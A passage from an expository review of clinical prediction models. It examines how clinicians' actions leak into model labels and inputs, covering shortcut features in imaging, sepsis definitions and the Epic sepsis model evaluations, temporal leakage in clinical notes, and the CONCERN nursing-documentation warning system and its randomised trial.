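Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse at hospitals outside their training data. Recognising the hospital helps a network predict pneumonia when pneumonia is much more common at some hospitals than at others. If a dataset had 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 300 from the first and 10 from the second, a network that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have an AUROC of 0.78.

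The scanner can have a similar effect, and sometimes it also reflects a doctor's judgement. Staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the look of a portable X-ray can indicate that someone considered the patient seriously ill.

One shortcut in skin cancer detection comes more directly from doctors' suspicion. They sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole that worries them, for example to mark it for removal. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite work by Winkler and colleagues showing that adding such marks to a photograph can reverse a network's classification.

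A pen mark resembles the blood culture order in the earlier example. It records a doctor's worry before anyone knows the diagnosis, and it has no effect on the mole. A network that relies on pen marks will tend to flag the moles the doctor suspected, even when the doctor was wrong, and will be least useful for moles that nobody has marked. A chest tube usually means doctors have already diagnosed the pneumothorax and begun treating it. The tube also changes the lung, and may still be in place after the pneumothorax has gone.

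Developers can erase a tube from an X-ray to test whether a network responds to tubes. But the edited image doesn't show an untreated patient, because the tube has already helped to re-expand the lung, whereas erasing the ink from a photograph of a mole leaves the mole as the doctor saw it. To get images of untreated patients, developers need X-rays taken before the tube went in.

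## Sepsis and deterioration alarms in wards and intensive care

Researchers have tested sepsis alarms by counting only the scores from before doctors ordered anything for sepsis, which is like testing a collapsed-lung model only on X-rays taken before the chest tube went in. But the usual definitions of sepsis, unlike those of a collapsed lung, treat doctors' actions as part of the evidence that a patient has the condition, so doctors' judgement affects the labels as well as the inputs.

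### How doctors' decisions define sepsis

No single test detects sepsis, so researchers find past cases by applying a set of criteria to patients' records. The set they use most, Sepsis-3, requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how well organs such as the lungs, liver and kidneys are working. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics at around the same time.

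A patient whom nobody suspects of having an infection can't meet these criteria, however ill they become. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their data leave out sepsis that doctors never treated. This can make a useful alarm look bad. Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis and doctors recognise and treat 90 of them. Alarm A goes off for those 90, while alarm B goes off for 80 of them and for the 10 whom doctors missed. Each alarm finds 90 of the 100 patients, but when measured against the records, A has a sensitivity of 100% and B has a sensitivity of 89%, and B's ten most useful alerts count as false alarms.

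Studies also apply Sepsis-3 differently. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* accepts antibiotics up to 72 hours after the culture order. Wong and colleagues accept them only up to 24 hours after, so a patient who had a culture on Monday and antibiotics on Wednesday could have sepsis in one study and not in the other. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin had no culture data for their study of 40,132 intensive care stays, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), so they counted at least three days of antibiotics as a suspected infection. All 4,134 patients with sepsis therefore had such a course, compared with 3% of the others.

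Some models predict the doctor's decision directly. The model in *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* uses three routinely monitored measurements to predict, four hours ahead, when the doctor will decide to start antibiotics. Although its inputs include no orders, its label is entirely a doctor's judgement.

### When sepsis begins, and when doctors would treat it

The definition also sets the time of onset, which determines how early an alarm appears to be. Suppose a blood test at 09:00 shows that the 71-year-old woman's kidneys are failing, which raises her SOFA score by two points. The Berlin researchers date onset from the rise in the SOFA score, so the 03:00 alarm would count as six hours early. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) date the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or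 the antibiotics, whichever came first. By that rule, her sepsis began at 02:30 and the alarm was half an hour late.

*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* explains that the labels in a public dataset from a 2019 prediction contest turn positive six hours before the estimated onset of sepsis, so that models learn to warn that early. If the woman's onset were 09:00, a model that learned these labels perfectly would start to warn at 03:00, after the doctor had ordered the culture.

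An alarm six hours before onset may be too late in real cases as well. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). An alarm six hours before onset would therefore come about an hour after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

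Clinicians probably notice sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward. All eight patients also had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how often the same clinicians would have treated patients who didn't need treatment. But the result gives good reason to doubt that Sepsis-3 onset is the right moment for an alarm to predict. Weissman and colleagues warn that using Sepsis-3 onset to prompt treatment could delay care.

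### Transfer to intensive care as a label

Deterioration alarms are meant to detect patients who are getting worse for any reason. Many of them predict transfer to intensive care, alone or together with death, as Sun and colleagues' models at Duke did. Transfer is convenient to predict because the record contains its exact time. But it's a decision that depends on whether a bed is free, how cautious the doctor is, and whether the patient wants intensive treatment.

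Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients who become equally ill. The first has plenty of intensive care beds and transfers 60 patients to intensive care, while the second has few free beds and transfers 30. If an alarm goes off for all 100 equally ill patients at each hospital, its positive predictive value for transfer is 60% at the first and 30% at the second. A model trained to predict transfer at the second hospital would also learn to give lower risks. Its inputs may include early steps in the decision to transfer, such as a request for an intensive care consultation.

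An alarm that staff can see may also affect the label it is meant to predict. Suppose it goes off for 100 patients, 20 of whom doctors would have transferred to intensive care anyway. If it leads doctors to transfer 10 more, its positive predictive value rises from 20% to 30%, whether or not those 10 needed intensive care.

Adding death to the label captures some patients who got worse and stayed on the ward, but treatment affects who dies. A label based on measurements, such as an hour of very low blood pressure, depends less on staff decisions, although staff still take more measurements from patients who worry them.

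### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could use a doctor's treatment of an infection to predict sepsis.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Outside researchers found an AUROC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). According to HealthDay (2021), the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and hadn't received antibiotics in time. Since the model caught about 33% in total, roughly four in five of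 the patients it caught had received timely antibiotics anyway.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The researchers considered billing codes too imprecise to show when sepsis began, which matters for a model meant to give early warning.

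Later studies mostly agreed with the lower figure, although results varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. TechTarget describes a study of five hospitals in which the model gave later warnings than simpler scores, including SOFA. Warnings would come late if the model's score rose only after doctors acted, but a slow response to changes in vital signs could also delay them.

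### Scores from before the first order

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first version could find sepsis before clinicians did. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. It used orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as proxies for clinicians recognising sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

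For each hospitalisation they took the patient's highest score up to a cut-off, because an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

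The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure prediction. In the last row, the positive predictive value is close to 4.9%, the share of hospitalisations that involved sepsis. Staff who responded to these alerts would have found future sepsis cases about as often as if they had chosen patients at random.

The results for individual orders help show what the model was using. Counting only the scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any type of order. With a cut-off at the first fluids, it was still 0.61. Kamran and colleagues suggest that cultures matter most because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of cases, but 38% of the lactate orders came from a standard set of orders, so some may reflect hospital procedure more than an individual doctor's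 concern.

Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when they received their first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. Any model might do worse with so much less data, even one that did not rely on doctors' actions.

To separate the two effects, the researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra 0.06 is better evidence that the Epic model relied on orders than the whole 0.15. It doesn't measure that reliance precisely, because the models differ in other ways and nursing scores can also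 reflect nurses' concern about a patient.

They also compared patients who had similar numbers of orders. The Epic model did worse before the first order at every level, but the gap was smaller when more data was available. This fits the researchers' conclusion that both dependence on orders and a lack of data contributed.

### Why an AUROC can fall below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.47 implies that septic patients look healthier than average. It's hard to see why a doctor's absence would cause this, but the way researchers choose each patient's score may explain it.

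A patient with more scores has more chances to get a high one, which affects the AUROC when it compares patients by their highest scores. If a model's scores are random numbers, and a septic patient has four before the cut-off while a patient without sepsis has six, the highest of the ten is equally likely to be any one of them. It belongs to the septic patient in 40% of such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.40.

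The Berlin researchers tested this effect on real data by training models on US intensive care records and applying them to other patients from that dataset and to patients at their own hospital. They used each patient's highest score, but patients without sepsis were often observed for longer. To correct for this, they paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and ended both patients' observation after the same number of hours. This raised the AUROC by 0.04 in the US data and by 0.08 in Berlin, with no change to the models.

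In Kamran and colleagues' study, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the study used scores from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, they had far more chances to get a high score. Their scores would also include any made after a culture or a dose of antibiotics was ordered, and those orders could have raised the scores if the model relied on them. Moving the cut-off earlier only for patients with sepsis would worsen both imbalances.

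This may explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5, and may partly explain why both models performed so badly. It makes 0.47 a poor estimate of how well the Epic model performed on patients nobody had begun to treat. The alerts were still poor, because a hospital that ran the model throughout each stay would have got the same 5% positive predictive value.

Other scoring methods can have the opposite bias. The Berlin researchers also took one score from each patient, six hours before the end of observation. For patients without sepsis, this was often shortly before they left intensive care, when they were doing well and easy to recognise as low-risk. Matching the observation times lowered the AUROC by 0.14 in the US data. The researchers prefer to count every hourly score and check whether sepsis followed within six hours. With that method and no matching, their main model had an AUROC of 0.84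 in the US data and 0.67 in Berlin.

### The updated Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues write that it dealt with earlier concerns about the model's methods, including the use of antibiotics as an input. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among the second version's inputs, so the model can still use some of what clinicians do.

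Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four US health systems, in 227,091 hospital or emergency department visits, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. Like Kamran and colleagues, they also moved the cut-off back to the first sepsis-related order, in this case an antibiotic, lactate or culture order:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
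| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The warning times are for patients whom the alarm correctly flagged. These results are much better than Kamran and colleagues' and are good evidence that the new version doesn't depend mainly on those three kinds of order. It could still use other signs of clinicians' concern that appear before those orders, such as a scan or another drug.

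The two cut-offs are similar. The main difference is that Kamran and colleagues also counted intravenous fluids, which had too little effect in the earlier study to explain much. The patients differed more. Kamran and colleagues studied patients admitted to the hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, half the visits without sepsis lasted about five hours or less. Many of those patients presumably went home with minor problems, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis.

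On the same visits, the first version's AUROC before onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, compared with 0.62 in Kamran and colleagues' study. The patients, the definition of sepsis and the scoring therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies. The model itself also improved, since the second version performed better than the first at every site, both before onset and before the first order.

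These figures leave out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count result yet. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, in which patients met the criteria within that hour. At Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all cases. Staff probably hadn't overlooked the excluded patients, since patients met the criteria only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics.

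The alarm was also in use during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that the number of sepsis cases didn't change significantly after the new version was introduced, and that hospitals had previously used the old version in the same way. These facts make a large effect less likely, but they don't rule out that the alarm changed which patients got the orders.

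### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version silently for almost six months at nine hospitals in New England. They retrained it on local data and then compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis. These were Sepsis-3, SEP-1 from the US quality measure, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track how common sepsis is.

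| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC, all visits | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | AUROC, patients admitted after an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The scores are the same in every row, but for patients like the woman recovering from bowel surgery, the AUROC ranges from 0.60 to 0.91 depending on which patients count as septic and when their sepsis begins. The overall AUROCs are also higher than those for patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, so much of the overall AUROC comes from distinguishing patients who could go home from those who couldn't.

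Accuracy also varied by hospital setting. For predicting sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to how much patients differ within each setting. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so a model has fewer differences to detect.

Dutta and colleagues then repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that accuracy wasn't significantly lower when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For blood cultures and antibiotics, that result is less informative than it looks, because their time of onset for Sepsis-3 was already the first culture or antibiotic, so cutting off the scores at those orders removed very little. The same applies to the Adult Sepsis Event. The AUROC fell only under SEP-1, which uses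 vital signs, blood tests and organ dysfunction to set the time of onset, and the fall was slight.

Their choice of onset means that the main Sepsis-3 result, an AUROC of 0.89, already comes largely from before the orders, which counts in the model's favour. But lactate isn't part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and the AUROC dropped to 0.75 with a cut-off at the first lactate order.

That drop is hard to interpret because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This area usually rises when the outcome is more common among the patients used to evaluate the model. The cut-off may therefore have left mostly patients who had a lactate test at some point, a group in which sepsis is more common and harder to tell apart from other illnesses. If so, the 0.75 would reflect a harder comparison as well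 as any dependence on the order.

### How many alerts staff would have to answer

A model with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise many false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. In Dutta and colleagues' study, a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%. Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke, has the same problem. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites, but areas under the precision-recall curve of only 0.177 to 0.252.

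These figures count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, a count by patient records a success, even though the nurse who responded on Monday found nothing wrong. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted individual scores, and found between 21 and 35 above the threshold for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours. When they included sepsis at any later time during the stay, the ratio fell to between 4 and 8.

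The gap was larger in a study of three hospitals near Boston that used the second version without local retraining. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted by patient and 0.62 when they counted by prediction. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means that the number of false alerts for every true one rose from about 6 to 24.

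Tuttle and colleagues attribute part of the higher figure to an uneven comparison. For patients with sepsis, the per-patient analysis used the highest score in the last eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was only 4.7 hours, which left few scores and therefore few chances of a false alarm. In Kamran and colleagues' study, the patients without sepsis had long stays, so the same kind of scoring could have lowered the AUROC.

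The 0.62 also comes from a harder test. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not score higher just by assigning more risk to the early hours, when most sepsis begins. In their data, 72% of cases began within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues' AUROCs calculated across individual predictions were higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 for a 12-hour horizon, but their hospitals had also retrained the model on local records. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health care journalist, that the company built the option of local retraining into the current model to deal with differences between hospitals.

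Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it goes off. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, it lowered the AUROC calculated per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, so the alarm is muted when it would be useful.

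It's unclear whether any of these alerts help patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis didn't get antibiotics any sooner when hospitals used the first Epic model. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues, who found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model was introduced. But Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alert may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die, and doctors start to diagnose 50 more patients with milder cases, of whom 2 die, mortality falls from 20% to about 15% even though the alert saved no one.

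## Clinical notes and nursing documentation as signals of concern

Doctors and nurses often write down what they expect to happen to a patient. After an operation, a surgeon may write that the patient will probably go home tomorrow, and a nurse may write that a patient seems more confused than yesterday. A model that uses notes can learn from these forecasts directly, whereas a sepsis model that uses orders has to infer them.

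The pattern of entries can also reveal concern. Suppose nurses on the 71-year-old woman's ward normally record vital signs every four hours. Her nurse records her breathing rate and oxygen level again at 02:45 and 03:30, adds a comment beside the second oxygen reading, and withholds a blood-pressure tablet due at 06:00. Each reading could be normal, but the extra entries, their timing and the withheld dose suggest that the nurse is worried.

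Other entries suggest that staff are not concerned about the patient. Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital, and in one of them a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input. They suggest that when staff document such minor problems, the patient is probably fairly stable.

### Discharge plans after spine surgery

*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) examines how a language model uses such plans to predict who will go home the day after spine surgery. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, by the same group (2026), describes the audit further. The patient numbers and main scores match, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

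The data cover 1,956 planned operations at one academic hospital, after which 438 patients (22%) went home the next day. The model was BioClinicalBERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on medical text. Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". The audit had five steps:

1. The researchers trained the model on the notes without removing any words.
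2. They scored the words in the training notes with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.
3. They flagged words that had very high scores and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. They blanked out the flagged words in the training notes and trained the model again with the same settings.
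5. They compared the two models on other patients' notes, with every word left in.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 57% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The test set had 88 patients who went home the next day. At these rates, the first model would flag about 98 patients, about 60 of them correctly, and the second would flag about 76, about 50 of them correctly.

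The drop of 0.03 in AUROC doesn't measure how much the discharge plans contributed. The second model could still respond to "discharge" in the test notes, because BioClinicalBERT had learned about such words before this experiment. The masking was also incomplete. In the researchers' example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow". They also didn't try masking random words, so some of the drop may be unrelated to discharge language.

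In the February paper, Cho and colleagues also combined the notes with other hospital data. After masking, a model that had found most next-day discharges found none, although its AUROC was still 0.91. But the scores after masking imply that only about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% in the full data, so the drop may come from a different sample or a mistake.

Cho and colleagues describe the planning phrases as temporal leakage, though they accept that some of this language may be legitimate planning. If a surgeon writes the plan on the day of the operation and the hospital runs the model that evening, the model isn't using information from the future.

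The experiment may have real temporal leakage elsewhere. For patients who stayed longer, the stated rule removed only notes from the day before discharge onwards. Taken literally, it would let the model use notes from the first three days after surgery for a patient who went home on day five. Those notes didn't exist on the evening of the operation, and a mention of the second day after surgery would reveal that the patient had stayed. Lasko and colleagues describe a common leak of this kind, in which the data for patients without the outcome cover their whole stay. However, Cho and colleagues also describe the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid the problem.

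Whether the model should use the surgeon's plan depends on who wants the prediction. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow would want the plan included, but the surgeon who wrote it learns nothing from the score. The score could also mislead a hospital looking for patients who are well enough to leave but have no discharge plan. High accuracy didn't require notes, since a model without them reached an AUROC of 0.95, mainly by using procedure codes and demographic details.

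### Care-limitation orders and diagnosis codes

A do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. A comfort-care order goes further and shifts the aim of treatment from prolonging life to relieving pain and distress. Both predict death in hospital, partly because doctors often discuss them when they expect a patient to die.

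Do-not-resuscitate orders also affect who dies. If CPR would save 20 of 100 patients whose hearts stop, orders ruling it out for all of them would raise the number of deaths from 80 to 100. An order may also reflect the patient's wishes more than a doctor's forecast, since some people decide years before their last illness that they don't want CPR.

A model that runs after such an order can legitimately use it, but predicting death for a patient in comfort care adds little, because staff already know the patient may die. These easy cases can still raise the model's overall AUROC, as chest tubes did for the X-ray networks.

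Diagnosis codes can record the same decisions, but coders finalise them after discharge. In Ramadan and colleagues' study, the code for do-not-resuscitate status was the most important input to one model and the second most important to another. In a third model, a code for a palliative care encounter multiplied the predicted odds of death by 98. Using these codes to predict the outcome of the same stay is temporal leakage, even if the doctor wrote the order on the second day, because the code was not yet in the record. A developer who wants that information can use the order itself.

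Hospitals mark some codes as "present on admission", but these codes still aren't safe to use, because coders add the mark after they assign the code.

Ramadan and colleagues deliberately used only codes, so their study doesn't show how far the score of a model that also used vital signs and laboratory results would fall if the codes were removed.

The same piece of information can be temporal leakage or not, depending on the form in which the model receives it and when:

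| Input | Prediction time | Temporal leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Note on the day of surgery that predicts discharge tomorrow | That evening | No |
| Note from two days after surgery | Evening of the surgery | Yes |
| Do-not-resuscitate order from day two | Day three | No |
| Diagnosis code for the same order | Day three | Yes |
| Vital signs from 03:00, entered at 03:05 | 04:00 | No |
| Vital signs from 03:00, entered at 06:30 | 04:00 | Yes |

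Late entry is a particular risk for models that use nursing records, because busy nurses sometimes enter several hours of observations at once. If researchers go by when the nurse took the measurements rather than when she entered them, they will give the model data that would not have been in the record until hours later.

### How CONCERN uses nurses' documentation

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is an early warning system that deliberately uses nurses' foresight. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Nurses have to record certain observations at set times, so when they record more than required, they have probably seen something that worries them.

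The 2021 version counts 15 kinds of entry over the past 12 hours. They include measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and comments on each. The counts don't include the measured values, so a breathing rate of 14 and one of 34 each count as one entry. The model also counts how often a nurse takes all five measurements together or only one, gives an as-needed drug, withholds a scheduled drug or writes a note. It counts entries at usual and unusual hours separately because the hour may be informative, as it can be for laboratory tests. It also uses the time and date, and 21 topics from nursing notes, such as chest pain, abnormal mental state and "general concern".

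Some entries are informative for reasons that only clinicians would know. For most hospital patients, breathing rate is the one vital sign that a nurse has to measure by hand, so frequent measurements take deliberate effort. Comments on blood oxygen often mean that the nurse keeps turning up the patient's oxygen supply to keep the reading normal. A model that uses only the reading would miss the patient's decline, but the comments show that something is wrong.

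Nurses may also notice changes that vital signs don't show. Rossetti and colleagues' examples include paler skin, small changes in mental state, and blood pressure that takes longer to recover after the nurse turns the patient over.

To test whether these patterns add information, they put CONCERN's score into a statistical model with two standard scores based on vital signs, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). They compared hazards, the rates at which patients had a first event such as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patients with a high CONCERN score had 6.7 times the hazard of those with a low one, compared with 1.7 times for MEWS and 1.6 times for NEWS. This is good evidence that documentation contains information that the two scores lack. But, as with nurses' worry scores, the nurse's concern can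 lead to some of these events, such as a transfer.

Rossetti and colleagues also report that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning than MEWS or NEWS. They calculated how many times more common a high score was among patients who would have an event a given number of hours later than among those who wouldn't. CONCERN's ratio 48 hours before an event was about the same as that of MEWS or NEWS six hours before.

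This doesn't mean that CONCERN finds the typical patient 42 hours sooner. For example, if 4% of patients who will have an event in 48 hours have a high score, and 0.5% of other patients do, the ratio is 8. That is a strong signal, but 96% of the patients who will have an event would not yet have a high score.

Some of the 23 nurses and doctors who tried a prototype were uneasy that it ignored clinical values. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining clinical values with counts of entries in the record improves prediction of death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. In intensive care records from 208 US hospitals, the AUROC was 0.67 with the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) alone, 0.67 with the counts alone, and 0.71 with both.

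The gain of 0.04 may not all come from nurses' concern. The combined model learned its own weights for the vital signs, while MEWS uses fixed weights for the same signs. For survivors, the researchers used data from shortly before discharge, when staff may measure patients less often because they are recovering. In the Berlin sepsis study, a similar choice made healthy patients easier to recognise. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes* reports a comparable gain, from 0.71 to 0.76, in patients with heart attacks, and describes it as clinically modest.

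### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether showing the score to staff helps patients. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and a correction has since appeared. The numbers here come from the 2024 preprint.

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals, half to CONCERN and half to usual care. In the CONCERN units, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name in the record system and updated every hour. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers could see it and open a screen with the reasons for the score. The system didn't interrupt them with an alert.

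The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays by adults:

| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
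| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |

The hazard of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one death avoided for every 250 patients. The average stay was 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without it, a reduction of about 9%, although the preprint's abstract gives 11.2%. Readmissions within 30 days didn't differ significantly.

Transfers to intensive care rose, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier treatment. That interpretation fits the lower mortality, but more transfers also use more intensive care capacity. Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand that capacity before they adopt such a system.

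The mortality result is hard to interpret because the table counts each stay only once, by its first event. A stay in which the patient moved to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer, not a death. More transfers could therefore lower the number of recorded deaths even if nobody's life was saved. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the CONCERN group, so this way of counting could explain the whole difference only if nearly all the additional transferred patients died. That seems unlikely, but it could explain some of the difference.

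The later deaths also affect the size of the benefit. Suppose 15% of the patients in each group whose first event was a transfer, sepsis or cardiac arrest later died. Total mortality would then be about 1.5% with CONCERN and 2.1% without it, a reduction of 28% instead of 42% before adjustment.

Care-limitation orders are another possible source of bias. The trial excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more patients who were about to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group.

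The two groups also started out slightly different. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients in the usual-care group had somewhat more chronic illness. The researchers adjusted for both differences but may not have fully removed their effects.

Other trials of predictive alerts haven't found a clear benefit. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled randomised trials and estimated that alerts from predictive models multiplied the odds of death by 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both a large benefit and serious harm, and they rated their confidence in the estimate as very low. Their mortality analysis had only 13,716 observations and excluded results reported as hazard ratios, as the CONCERN trial's were, so it doesn't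 contradict that trial. But it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from other alerts.

### Why passing on a nurse's concern can help

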